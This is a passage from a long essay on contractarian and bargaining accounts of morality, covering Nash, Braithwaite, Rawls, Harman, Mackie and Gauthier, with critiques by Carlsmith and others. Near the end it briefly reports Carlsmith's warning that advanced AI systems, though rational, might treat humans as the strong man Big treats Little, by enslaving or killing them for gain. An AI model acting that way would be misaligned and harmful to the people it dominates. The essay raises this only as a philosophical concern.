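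A and B are equally good bargainers in every row of the table, so skill cannot explain why B's share shrinks. Poverty can hurt him even when both disagreement payoffs are zero. Suppose B needs the first few pounds so badly that his utility is the square root of the sum he receives, while A still values every pound equally. The product of their utilities is then largest when B gets 33 pounds and A gets 67.

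The assumption of equal skill also excludes some ordinary advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one party can make a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse, the first does best to offer slightly more than the other's disagreement payoff and keep the rest.

Not everyone accepts Nash's conditions either. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) start from different axioms and reach a different unique answer. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of the most he could have gained, so the poor man would get 38 pounds instead of 33. Oddly, under Nash's rule a person can lose when new options appear that are all better for him, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has defects too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution meets every condition that seems reasonable, so a theorist who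 picks one is making a value judgement. This makes it harder to derive the content of morality from rationality alone.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Richard Braithwaite brought this mathematics into moral philosophy in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in December 1954. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) imagines two neighbours, Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. Each most wants to play while the other is silent, and his second choice is to listen while the other plays. Luke's last choice is for both to play at once, while Matthew's is for neither to play.

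The payoffs below keep the proportions that the Stanford Encyclopedia gives for the game, with the fractions removed. Luke's payoff comes first.

| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | 1, 0 | 3, 9 |
| Luke plays | 6, 2 | 0, 1 |

Braithwaite takes the din as the disagreement point. It is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew has a threat advantage.

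Unlike Nash, Braithwaite wanted to compare the two men's gains directly, which required a common unit. Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains how Braithwaite chose one. A man's prudential strategy is the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. Braithwaite assumed that, if his neighbour stayed prudent, each man would gain the same amount by switching from his prudential strategy to the one that minimizes his neighbour's maximum payoff. In this game that makes 4 of Luke's units worth 5 of Matthew's. If Luke plays alone on a fraction *x* of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, Luke gains 3 + 3*x* and Matthew gains 8 − 7*x*, compared with both playing at once. These gains are equal in the common unit when *x* is 17/43, so out of every 43 evenings Luke gets 17 and Matthew gets 26.

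Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt to apply mathematics to a real moral problem, and reports that a philosopher of the Oxford school laughed at the "absurd computations". But Suppes doubted that the musicians would accept the common unit, because Braithwaite defended it almost entirely by geometry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Nash's rule for dividing the evenings gives Luke only one in fourteen, or about 3 in 43. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would give him about 16 in 43, so both rules favour Matthew, as Braithwaite's does.

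Rawls (1999; first edition 1971) objects in *A Theory of Justice* that Matthew gets more evenings only because he minds the din less. In his version of the example, Matthew is a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew then loses nothing if they fail to agree, so on Braithwaite's analysis it is fair for him to drum whenever he likes. This is the last row of the division of 100, in which the stronger party already has everything he could want. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. He writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice," because people accept principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning.

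A defender of Braithwaite might correctly reply that Matthew has threatened nobody, and that Luke still does better with 17 evenings than with a din every night. But neither point explains why a taste for noise should entitle anyone to more evenings. If that taste did count, Matthew could improve his claim by learning to like the din even more.

Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, observes that Rawls's complaint is related to the vulnerability objection but distinct from it. Rawls's complaint concerns Luke, who has something to bargain with but gets too little for it, while the vulnerability objection concerns those who, like the stray dog, have nothing to bargain with.

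### Choosing without knowing who one is

According to Rawls, Braithwaite chose the wrong starting point, because nobody can work out what is fair by applying a theory of bargaining to people's existing circumstances and preferences. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later restatement of Rawls's theory, in which he says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society.

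He therefore imagines an original position, in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, talents, strength, tastes or generation. A musician who does not know whether he is Luke or Matthew cannot use his tolerance of noise to get more evenings. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s, asking which arrangement a person would choose if he had an equal chance of occupying anyone's place in it.

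Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what such a person would choose, a dispute that *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) mentions before turning to its own experiments on Nash's product. Harsanyi's chooser maximises expected value, which with equal chances means the highest average. Rawls's chooser first makes the worst position as good as possible. Suppose two clans and a third people can all live in freedom, with a payoff of 50 for each group, or the clans can enslave the third people, with payoffs of 90, 90 and 0. Slavery has the higher average, 60 against 50, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept it, while Rawls's would reject it. Harsanyi could reply that 0 is far too high for the life of a slave. At −40 the average falls below 47, and his chooser rejects slavery too. But his answer still depends on how much the slaves suffer compared with what the clans gain, so hiding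 people's identities removes the clans' bargaining power without guaranteeing the third people's freedom.

In some ways the people in Rawls's original position still resemble bargainers. He assumes they are "mutually disinterested", meaning they will not sacrifice their interests to one another. He doesn't mean that human beings are selfish, and he allows that people may find, once the veil lifts, that they love others and want to help them. He leaves these attachments out because he wants a theory of justice that does not rely on them. If the parties cannot agree, they are left with general egoism, in which everyone does as he pleases.

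However, Rawls's veil of ignorance leaves the parties nothing to bargain about, because they all have the same information and the same reasons, so one of them could choose for everybody. The coordination account begins with a conflict between people who know what they want and what they can get, and Rawls deliberately removes that conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the purpose of the veil as ensuring complete impartiality of judgement.

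Whether the veil brings in a moral premise depends on how unequal the parties are. Suppose A gets 40 and B gets −20 if they fail to agree. Bargaining gives A 80, while a choice behind the veil would presumably give each of them 50. A would prefer 80, but 50 is still better than the 40 he gets without an agreement, so the equal split is mutually advantageous. A defender of the coordination account can then treat the veil as one way for people to choose among rules that benefit them all. Binmore (2007) holds a similar view, since he thinks everyday fairness norms share the structure of Rawls's original position.

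But if A can take all 100 alone, the equal split gives him 50 less, and he has no self-interested reason to accept it. He would accept it only if he already believed that his strength should not count. The same is true whenever he can get more than 50 without B's consent. The veil therefore fits within the coordination account when people have roughly equal power. When one side is much stronger, it adds a demand for impartiality that the stronger side's interests do not support.

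A person can accept that demand out of fairness without being fond of the weak, so accepting it is not quite the same as having terminal concern for them. The demand does move Rawls from contractarianism to contractualism, because he asks what people could justify to one another as equals. How far it protects the weak also depends on whose place the choosers might occupy, and Rawls set severe disability aside.

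### Lewis and agreement without a meeting

Real societies do not sit down to negotiate their moral rules, with or without a veil of ignorance. David Lewis showed in *Convention* (1969) that shared expectations can sustain a rule that nobody proposed. To explain why people come to expect one solution rather than another, Lewis drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had argued in 1960 that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out. An option can stand out just because people chose it last time.

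Precedent of this kind can weaken the link between people's power and the terms they settle on. If earlier tenants of the two flats always took alternate evenings, that arrangement stands out to Luke and Matthew too. Matthew might have bargained for more, but on Luke's evenings he does better staying silent than playing over Luke, so he gains nothing by breaking the pattern on his own. Precedent can also preserve a bad arrangement after the people who imposed it have lost power.

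### Harman on harming and helping

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. He used this idea to explain why the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. Most people, for example, think it much worse to push a man into a river than to walk past while he drowns. Rich and poor, or strong and weak, both gain if nobody harms anybody. But a strict duty to help would mostly require the rich to help the poor, and the rich have little reason to agree to it. The two groups therefore tacitly agree to a strong rule against harming and a weak rule in favour of helping.

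Harman's argument can be put in terms of Nash's formula, though he does not use it. The figures below are invented, and each is a gain over having no rules. The rich gain less than the poor from a ban on harm because they can pay for guards.

| Rule | Gain to the rich | Gain to the poor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not harm | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Do not harm, and help when it costs little | 3 | 15 | 45 |
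| Do not harm, and help even when it costs a lot | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Do not harm, and share everything equally | −3 | 35 | no agreement |

The parties agree on the second rule, which is close to what many people believe. They think you must throw a drowning man a rope, but need not sell your house to feed strangers. The argument can also help to explain a case that is difficult for utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces the most welfare overall. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. That verdict makes sense if the rule against harming people is much stricter than the rule requiring us to help them. Harman adds that the bargain covers only certain harms. A shopkeeper who raises his prices, for instance, makes his customers worse off but does not harm them in the relevant sense.

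Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, doubts that the bargain would turn out this way. Harman treats the rich as the strong because they can afford armies, but the poor usually outnumber them, which is also a source of strength. So the terms should vary considerably between societies. Lomasky also asks why the bargainers would count killing infants as a serious harm, since infants can offer nothing and threaten nobody. Harman could say that parents bargain for their children, as the fathers do in Lucretius's story, but an unwanted infant has nobody to bargain for it.

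The surgeon case also helps Harman less than it first appears to. Lomasky notes that rich and poor are about equally likely to suffer from failing organs, so they should find it easier to agree about sharing organs than about sharing income. Suppose six people know that five of them will need a transplant, but not which five. Each person's chance of survival is five in six if surgeons may kill the healthy one, and one in six if they may not. Self-interested bargainers would seem to have a strong reason to allow the operation. Perhaps they would fear corrupt surgeons, or would stop going to hospital, but then that fear would explain the prohibition, and the difference in power between rich and poor would not.

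Lomasky offers another explanation of why harming people seems worse than failing to help them. He thinks people have natural rights of the kind John Locke described, which are violated by attacking them but not by merely failing to help. This easily covers infants. But Lomasky admits that he has only sketched the explanation, and that philosophers have not shown where such rights come from.

The rule against harm could also be stricter than the duty to help for practical reasons that don't depend on rights or unequal power. A person can avoid harming anyone, but she cannot help everyone at once. It is also usually clear who committed an assault, whereas if a hundred people could have fed a starving man, it is hard to know whom to blame. Even equally rich people would therefore have reason to make the rule against harm stricter. This explanation also relies on coordination, but its predictions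 differ from Harman's. If Harman is right, duties to help should be stronger in societies where wealth is more equal, or where everyone runs a similar risk of needing help. Equality should make much less difference if the difficulty lies in knowing whom to blame.

Lomasky's last objection concerns justification. If a poor man learns that people think harming is worse than failing to help only because the rich refused better terms, he will probably take the distinction less seriously. Harman answers that this reaction assumes moral relativism is false, since a relativist expects moral rules to be compromises. Lomasky replies that Harman set out to show that relativism best explains people's moral intuitions, so he cannot dismiss the intuitions that conflict with it.

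Lomasky has the stronger argument in this exchange, but he has not refuted the claim that moral rules come from bargaining, since a rule can come from an unfair bargain. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (online 2009), Harman himself denies that whatever a society accepts is just. People can use some of the principles they accept to criticise other principles. The poor man can appeal to such a principle if earlier bargains left him one he can use.

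### Mackie: making up for limited sympathy

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie denies that there are objective moral values and treats morality as something people have made. He thinks they need it because resources are limited and people care much more about themselves, their families and their friends than about strangers. If people acted only on those feelings, they would often end up in conflicts that leave everyone worse off, and morality is a device for counteracting this.

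The Stanford Encyclopedia connects Mackie's view with an example from Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *The Emergence of Norms*, which also appeared in 1977. Two gunners hold a mountain pass against an advancing enemy. If both stay, they stop the enemy but risk injury. If both run, the enemy captures them, and if only one runs, he escapes while the other dies. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two traders. The gunners could save themselves by chaining each other to the gun, and on this view a moral rule against deserting one's comrades serves the same purpose as the chain.

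Conflicting ideals, as well as limited sympathy, make such rules necessary. Rawls points out that the ideals of saints and heroes can conflict as bitterly as anyone's interests. Two people who both care deeply about everybody's salvation may still go to war over how to achieve it.

It is doubtful that moral rules always leave the people bound by them better off, though the example of the gunners also suggests that they do. A debtor and a man who wants a servant might both prefer that the debtor sell himself into slavery, but morality forbids the sale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. A defender could answer that allowing such sales would worsen the bargaining position of other poor people, but then the ban protects those people at the expense of the two who wanted to trade.

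The chain also works only while locked. A gunner who slips free while his comrade stays chained is in much the same position as Hume's sensible knave, and telling him that the purpose of morality is to stop him does not help.

Mackie describes morality as a device that makes up for limited sympathy, which is a wider purpose than the gunners' example shows. The gunners' rule benefits both of them, but such a device might also protect those who receive no sympathy and can give nothing in return. A rule against tormenting stray dogs would serve that purpose well, even though it gets nobody out of a prisoner's dilemma. If people maintain moral rules only for their own gain, they have little reason to make that one.

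## Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from self-interest, 1986

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that people who care only about themselves still have a reason to do their part when nothing forces them to. He defends the traditional idea that morality is a rational and impartial limit on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists usually equate rationality with maximising one's own utility, which makes a rational limit on that pursuit sound like a contradiction. Gauthier's answer begins with situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone ends up worse off if each person maximises directly.

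The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls Gauthier's account the most complete and influential contemporary contractarian theory. Gauthier explains why a self-interested person would keep agreements, how such people would divide the gains, and where their bargaining must start. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006) says that Gauthier wanted to answer Hobbes's Foole morally rather than politically. He thought reason can lead people to keep their covenants without a sovereign to force them.

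Gauthier's bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare. He doesn't claim that real people are like this, but he wants morality to bind anyone who is. A theorist faces difficulties either way. If the bargainers lack the feelings that real people have, real people may not want to keep the bargain. If they have those feelings, others can exploit them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports Susan Dimock's worry that women would suffer most from this, because most cultures train them to put other people first.

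### Keeping an agreement when cheating would pay

A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings him the most utility, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does her part in a joint plan if two conditions hold:

1. She would do better if everyone followed the plan than if everyone acted separately, and about as well as she would under a fair agreement.
2. She expects to do better by taking part than if everyone acted separately, given what she knows about the people she is dealing with.

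The second condition stops known cheats from exploiting her.

Suppose a buyer must pay in advance for grain, and the merchant is about to leave the country for good. In the trade game, each side gets 2 if both deal honestly and 1 if both cheat, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 3. A merchant who is a straightforward maximiser will take the money and keep the grain. A buyer who foresees this won't pay, so both get 1. A merchant who is a constrained maximiser would deliver, so a buyer who recognises this will pay, and both get 2.

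She isn't protecting her reputation, since she is leaving. Gauthier says that someone who keeps bargains only to protect future dealings "exhibits no real constraint". The distinction matters even between regular partners. If two straightforward maximisers know which deal will be their last, both will cheat in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the deal before, so they will cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first. Two constrained maximisers who recognised each other as such would cooperate even in the last deal.

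Some game theorists, including Ken Binmore, have called Gauthier's argument inconsistent, because cheating is always each player's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Sugden rejects this criticism in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. He takes payoffs to describe what each person would choose in a decision that involved nobody else. On this reading, the definition of payoffs cannot settle what a rational person should do when results also depend on other people's choices.

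Sugden compares constrained maximisation with team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do before asking what each of them should do. He imagines two footballers who have no time to speak. If the first passes left and the second runs left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring. The chance is 11 per cent if both choose right and zero if they choose differently. They should obviously both choose right, but a player who asks only what is best given his teammate's choice will find that left is best if his teammate goes left. If they reason as a team, they both choose right, and neither would gain by abandoning the plan. The merchant would gain by abandoning hers, so Gauthier also has to show that she is better off being a person who sticks to such plans.

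### How well people must recognise one another

This depends on how often she can tell whom to trust and how often others can tell that she is trustworthy. Here, cooperators are constrained maximisers and defectors are straightforward maximisers. Exploiting someone yields 1, being exploited yields 0, mutual cooperation yields *u*₂, and non-cooperation yields *u*₁, with *u*₂ greater than *u*₁. Cooperators make up a share *r* of the population. Two cooperators who meet recognise each other with probability *p*, and a defector who meets a cooperator exploits her with probability *q*. All other meetings end in non-cooperation.

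A cooperator therefore starts from *u*₁, gains *u*₂ − *u*₁ whenever she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses *u*₁ whenever a defector fools her. On average she gets:

*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*qu*₁

A defector gains 1 − *u*₁ whenever he fools a cooperator, so on average he gets:

*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁)

Cooperators do better when the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting *u*₁ from both and dividing by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives the condition:

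*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/(*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁))

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit cooperators, and the second reflects the danger of meeting defectors. If *u*₁ is 1/3 and *u*₂ is 2/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*.

| Share of cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 |

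Suppose half the people in a town are cooperators, who recognise one another 90 per cent of the time and are fooled by defectors 20 per cent of the time. The ratio of these rates is 4.5, above the 3 needed for cooperators to do better, and they average a payoff of 0.45 against 0.40 for defectors. If cooperators were fooled 40 per cent of the time, the ratio would fall to 2.25, and defectors would do better unless more than 80 per cent of the town were cooperators. If they were fooled 45 per cent of the time or more, cooperating would bring no advantage, whatever the share of cooperators. The required ratio is above 1 for any payoffs, so people who trust cooperators and defectors equally often have no self-interested reason to become cooperators.

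The formula also assumes that everyone is equally easy to fool. Suppose one man in the first town is unusually trusting, and defectors fool him six times in ten. He averages 0.38 as a cooperator but would average 0.40 as a defector, because his neighbours are no better than before at spotting a cheat. Gauthier's reasoning implies that he should stop being honest, although many people would say his neighbours should stop taking advantage of him. A gifted liar who fools cooperators six times in ten averages 0.53 by cheating, so he has no reason to become a cooperator.

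The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed Gauthier in two essays in 2021, points out that in Gauthier's theory a potential victim's moral protection depends partly on their ability to detect deceit. The same man may be safe from a clumsy con artist but have no claim against a skilled one. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters better than by guessing, though not perfectly. Whether they are translucent enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a village and a city full of strangers.

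Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, first improves the model by including accidents in which one cooperator trusts another, who mistakes her for a defector and cheats her. He then argues that even the improved version works only for one person joining a population that follows fixed rules. The formula supports this criticism, because it treats *r* as given. If everyone is choosing what sort of person to be, *r* depends on their choices. When *p*/*q* is 3, a person does better by cooperating if more than half of the others cooperate, and by defecting if fewer do. Nobody would gain by being the first cooperator in a population of defectors, so people already in Hobbes's state of war cannot reason their way out of it one at a time.

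Later theorists have modelled translucency without requiring players to give up maximising. In *Translucent Players* (2014), a player believes that if he switches strategy, the other player will detect this with some probability and switch too. In the trade game, a player who tries to cheat gets 1 if he is detected in time and 3 if he isn't, so honesty is at least as good whenever the chance of detection is one half or more. A straightforward maximiser therefore has a reason to deal honestly when both sides act at once, but the merchant who already has the buyer's money, whom Gauthier most needs to convince, still has none.

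### Must a rational disposition make each act rational?

Even when the recognition condition holds, it follows only that being disposed to cooperate benefits you. Carlsmith doubts that acting on such a disposition must be rational too. Suppose an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" You press it and collect the money, and an hour later your flatmate shouts the word. Pressing the button was sensible, but tearing out your hair now seems pointless. The merchant who has already been paid seems to be in a similar position.

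Carlsmith notes that the eccentric pays for pressing the button, whatever happens later, whereas the buyer pays only because he expects the merchant to deliver. This difference helps Gauthier, because a discerning buyer would not trust someone who was going to reconsider once she had the money. Gauthier holds that a rational person can examine the standard by which she makes decisions and replace it with one that serves her better. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), Edward McClennen defends a related idea called resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and carries it out because she does better that way than by reconsidering at every step. In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization* (1997), Dean also argues that some acts can be rational without maximising the agent's utility.

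These replies explain why a rational person might want to be an honest merchant, but what happens when she has to deliver is less clear. If an unbreakable habit makes her hand over the grain, she is no longer choosing. If she has come to hate cheating, she most wants to deliver, so she isn't constraining herself. Gauthier needs her to be free to keep the grain, to stand to gain by keeping it, and still to judge that she has more reason to deliver. Many honest people do think like this, but they would usually say they deliver because they promised. Gauthier has to supply a reason that would also move someone who attaches no importance to promises as such.

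Uzan-Milofsky reports that by 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several key points of the book, though he still believed in a contractarian morality. He came to think that the Foole's challenge is better represented by an assurance game, in which each person prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, so the only difficulty is whether they can trust each other. This makes cooperation much easier to defend, but the Foole is not playing an assurance game, because he would rather cheat a partner who has already performed.

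### Dividing the gains

People who are willing to keep an agreement still have to decide on its terms. Gauthier's rule is minimax relative concession. Each party works out the most she could gain without leaving anyone else worse off than if there were no agreement. Her relative concession is the proportion of that gain she gives up. The parties choose the arrangement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

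Suppose a merchant and a ship's captain can organise a voyage in only four ways. The figures are invented, and each is the gain compared with having no agreement.

| Plan | Merchant's gain | Captain's gain | Merchant's concession | Captain's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 17 | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0% |

The largest concession is 40 per cent under the second plan and 50 per cent or more under the others, so they choose the second plan. Nash's rule would pick the third, because the product of the gains is 85 under that plan and 84 under the second. The merchant could object that the third plan requires her to give up half of what she could have had, when nobody needs to give up more than 40 per cent. Since Gauthier's rule compares proportions, it does not matter that the two people measure their gains on different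 scales. In ordinary two-person bargaining, where the parties can also use lotteries, his rule gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his parties are now rational cooperators, who do not want to waste any possible benefit of cooperation. They choose the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. In the example, the second plan gives the merchant 60 per cent of her possible gain and the captain 70 per cent, and no other plan gives both of them at least 60 per cent. So they still choose the second plan, but without bargaining.

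### Does the proviso assume the morality it should explain?

Any such rule measures gains from a starting point, and if the starting point is unjust, the result will be too. Armed riders who would otherwise burn the farms can ask for tribute and truthfully say that everyone gains. Gauthier's remedy is the Lockean proviso, a principle adapted from John Locke. It forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's, and lets them worsen another's only if they must do so to avoid worsening their own. Gauthier judges whether people are better or worse off by comparing their situation with how they would have fared without any interaction, roughly as if the other person did not exist.

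The riders are better off because they plunder the farmers, so their threats cannot count in the bargain. The proviso also changes one of the earlier divisions of 100 pounds. When A had another offer worth 40 and could do 20 pounds' worth of damage to B, he got 80, but if the damage no longer counts, he gets 70. He keeps the advantage of the other offer because it leaves B no worse off than if A had never existed.

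The proviso does less to protect Luke, the pianist, from his neighbour Matthew's trumpet. If Luke didn't exist, Matthew could play in peace every evening, which is what he most wants. When Matthew plays over the piano, he is limiting the loss that Luke's presence causes him, not bettering himself at Luke's expense. Rawls's complaint about taste for noise therefore still applies.

A self-interested person needs a reason to accept the proviso before there is any agreement. Gauthier thinks the need for people to comply later provides one, since someone forced into a bargain has no reason to keep it once the force is gone. He excludes threats for two reasons. Carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it, so a rational person would not do it. Threats also tend to leave both sides worse off, so rational people would do well to agree in advance not to make them. Carlsmith finds the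 second reason better. Gauthier's agents can bind themselves to keep promises even when keeping them is against their interest, so it is hard to see why they could not bind themselves to carry out threats.

Uzan-Milofsky argues that Gauthier's premises already contain morality. To leave the state of nature, his agents must adopt a "fully rational" way of thinking in which they pursue mutual advantage. In her view, this amounts to giving them equal bargaining power, so Gauthier assumes the impartiality that the bargain was supposed to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dispute about symmetry, the assumption that the parties are similarly placed. John Thrasher argued in 2014 that a contractarian has no right to assume symmetry, and Johanna Thoma defended the assumption in 2015.

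Carlsmith tests the proviso with the example of an island that grows ten units of fruit. A strong man, Big, takes all of it and then beats a weaker man, Little, to make him grow five more. Big later offers to stop the beatings if Little will work willingly. According to Gauthier, Little should refuse and hold out for the terms they would negotiate if Big had never beaten him. But Big can hold out too, and his self-interest gives him no reason to give way first. Big will not bargain at all if respecting the proviso would leave him worse off than carrying on as before. In that case, Gauthier advises Little to accept the unfair terms, which he calls acquiescence rather than compliance.

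Carlsmith adds that the verdict may depend on an irrelevant fact, namely how much the island would have produced with only Big on it. If it would have produced twenty units, Big is no better off with his fifteen than he would have been alone, so the proviso may not forbid the beatings.

Gauthier concedes that his argument for the proviso assumes the parties are equally rational, and that a large difference in technology undermines this assumption. His concession applies to many historical conquests. Between parties of similar strength, the proviso may be a sensible rule because each can punish the other for plundering. Where one side is much stronger, the proviso serves the same function as Rawls's veil of ignorance and requires the strong to give up an advantage that it is in their interest to use.

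### Keeping a bargain nobody made

Gauthier asks people to respect minimax relative concession because they would have agreed to it in a situation they were never in. Ronald Dworkin had already argued in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Carlsmith adds that people would have agreed to all sorts of things. You would probably have agreed to tear out your hair on hearing "Eureka!" for ten million dollars, but since nobody made you the offer, you have no reason to do it. Gauthier has to explain why his hypothetical bargain gives people a reason to comply when this one does not.

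Contractarians usually reply that the bargain is a thought experiment that shows what rationality requires of people who can gain by cooperating. Gauthier also wrote in 2013 that following the bargain's terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this attractive but doesn't see why it should persuade an egoist, who may not care whether society resembles one.

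A better reply would be that, in practice, cooperators shun anyone who rejects fair terms, which could well be true of some groups. But then a self-interested person has reason to accept whatever terms her actual partners insist on, and those terms depend on local custom and power. A farmer among armed riders, for example, would benefit from being known to pay tribute reliably, even though Gauthier's bargain would have abolished the tribute.

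Carlsmith is not troubled by constrained maximisation itself, and says he is happy to honour some commitments that go against his immediate interest. He finds it hardest to justify this particular bargain, in which the parties know so much about who everyone is. People might also have made an agreement behind Rawls's veil, which would favour different rules.

### The homeless man

Carlsmith imagines a bored egoist who finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. If all the earlier difficulties were solved and the homeless man counted as a party to the bargain, Gauthier could say that the egoist made a mistake, because the disposition to do such things would shut him out of valuable cooperation. But that would make beating the man a complicated kind of imprudence, like saving too little for retirement. The victim's pain would matter only because it would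 have led him to demand a rule against beatings. Someone who felt guilty afterwards would normally think about the man he hurt, and hardly at all about his own lost opportunities.

It also follows that a being need not feel anything to take part in the bargain. If a machine without any experiences had strong preferences and useful things to offer, an egoist would have the same kind of reason to respect its wishes as he has to leave the homeless man alone.

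Carlsmith once thought this objection decisive, but he now gives it less weight. He sympathizes with the view that a person's reasons depend on what that person cares about. People who hold this view can appeal to the homeless man's welfare when talking to those who care about it, and so can Gauthier, but neither can use it to persuade an egoist who doesn't care. Gauthier at least tries to find a reason that applies to the egoist too, and any such reason must involve something the egoist wants. Carlsmith also thinks Gauthier captures something familiar about morality, which people often experience as a burden, like taxes.

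These are fair points in favour of the authority claim, but they support the content claim much less. Explaining why an egoist should leave the man alone does not by itself explain why beating him is wrong, and people who already care about him for his own sake do not need the bargain to see that it is wrong.

### Big and Little

The homeless man was a party to the bargain only because Carlsmith assumed it, and Carlsmith drops that assumption in his next case. Big and Little can each make one happy day for himself or two for the other. Each gets two happy days if both give, but only one if both act for themselves. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive.

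If Big is an egoist, he gains nothing by cooperating, because mutual giving would bring him two days and burning Little would bring him three. Even if Little gave him everything and got nothing back, Big would have three days, two from Little and one he made himself, which is no more than he would get by burning Little. The proviso doesn't protect Little, because it limits only what people may do to those they intend to cooperate with.

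Carlsmith then makes Little less useful. If Little can give Big only 1.1 days, an egoist choosing between fair exchange and burning Little will burn him, because that yields 1.2 days. Little could still try to save himself by working for nothing. That would bring Big 2.1 days in all, so self-interest might recommend slavery instead of murder. If Little has nothing to offer, Big can do whatever he likes to him for the slightest gain.

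No one in the example both cares about Little and is strong enough to protect him. Even if there were such a person, their affection would not come from the bargain. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon replies that the contract covers only part of morality and that other reasons forbid torturing an animal for fun. Gauthier cannot give this reply, because he set out to build morality from rational self-interest alone.

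Gauthier himself accepted, in a passage that critics often cite, that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. Peter Vallentyne, quoted in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, adds children and future generations. He explains that these groups offer able-bodied adults now living nothing that the adults could not get without their agreement. Being useful is therefore not enough to be included in the bargain. An ox, for example, is useful to a farmer but is excluded because he can make it plough without its agreement.

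Gauthier tells readers who find this shocking to trust the theory over their intuitions. He asks what weight a moral intuition can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. This reply is consistent, but it works only for someone who already accepts that premise, and the treatment of Little is a reason to doubt it. Later contractarians tried to include disabled people in the bargain. Carlsmith would rather call what Gauthier describes "cooperation" and keep the word "morality" for something wider. He also warns against assuming that very capable agents, including advanced AI systems, will become cooperative liberals just because they are rational, since they might stand to humans as Big stands to Little.

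### The liberal individual

Gauthier expected people in the society he envisaged to become less calculating. Near the end of the book he describes a "liberal individual", who enters cooperative arrangements because they benefit her and then comes to care about the people she shares them with. This is most likely when nobody could enjoy the activity alone, as with playing in an orchestra. A musician may join for the pleasure of performing and end up wanting the other players to do well for their own sake. Fair terms help, because people who know that nobody is exploiting them can more easily be generous.

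Carlsmith finds this picture appealing and suggests another reason it might be accurate. People who cooperate must constantly work out what others want, and simply caring about that may take less effort than calculating each time how it affects their own interests. He imagines meeting aliens with completely different values, avoiding a war with them, and feeling real affection for them afterwards because they could have cheated and did not. He also thinks that much of everyday moral life consists of reciprocity and reputation, and that philosophers who discuss only heroic sacrifices tend to overlook this. Agreements like those Gauthier describes may prevent wars even if they leave out much of what people hoped morality would contain.

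If Gauthier is right about the liberal individual, instrumental concern can grow into terminal concern. This depends on human psychology, however, and a rational egoist with a different psychology might cooperate for a lifetime without coming to like anyone. The affection Gauthier describes is also for partners, and it grows out of what people do together. The musicians may come to love one another and become kinder to everyone else, but he gives them no reason to care about someone who will never be able to play.

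## People and animals left out of the bargain: the critics of 1989 to 2009

Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual benefit leaves out animals and people born with severe disabilities. From 1989 onwards, a series of critics argued that this shows such a morality to be false or incomplete. Their argument, the vulnerability objection, runs as follows:

1. If coordination fully explains morality, people owe a being only the protection that rules for their mutual advantage give it.
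2. Such rules protect a being only if it can benefit or harm the parties enough to make including it worthwhile.
3. Some people and animals can do neither.
4. People nevertheless owe them something, such as not torturing them.
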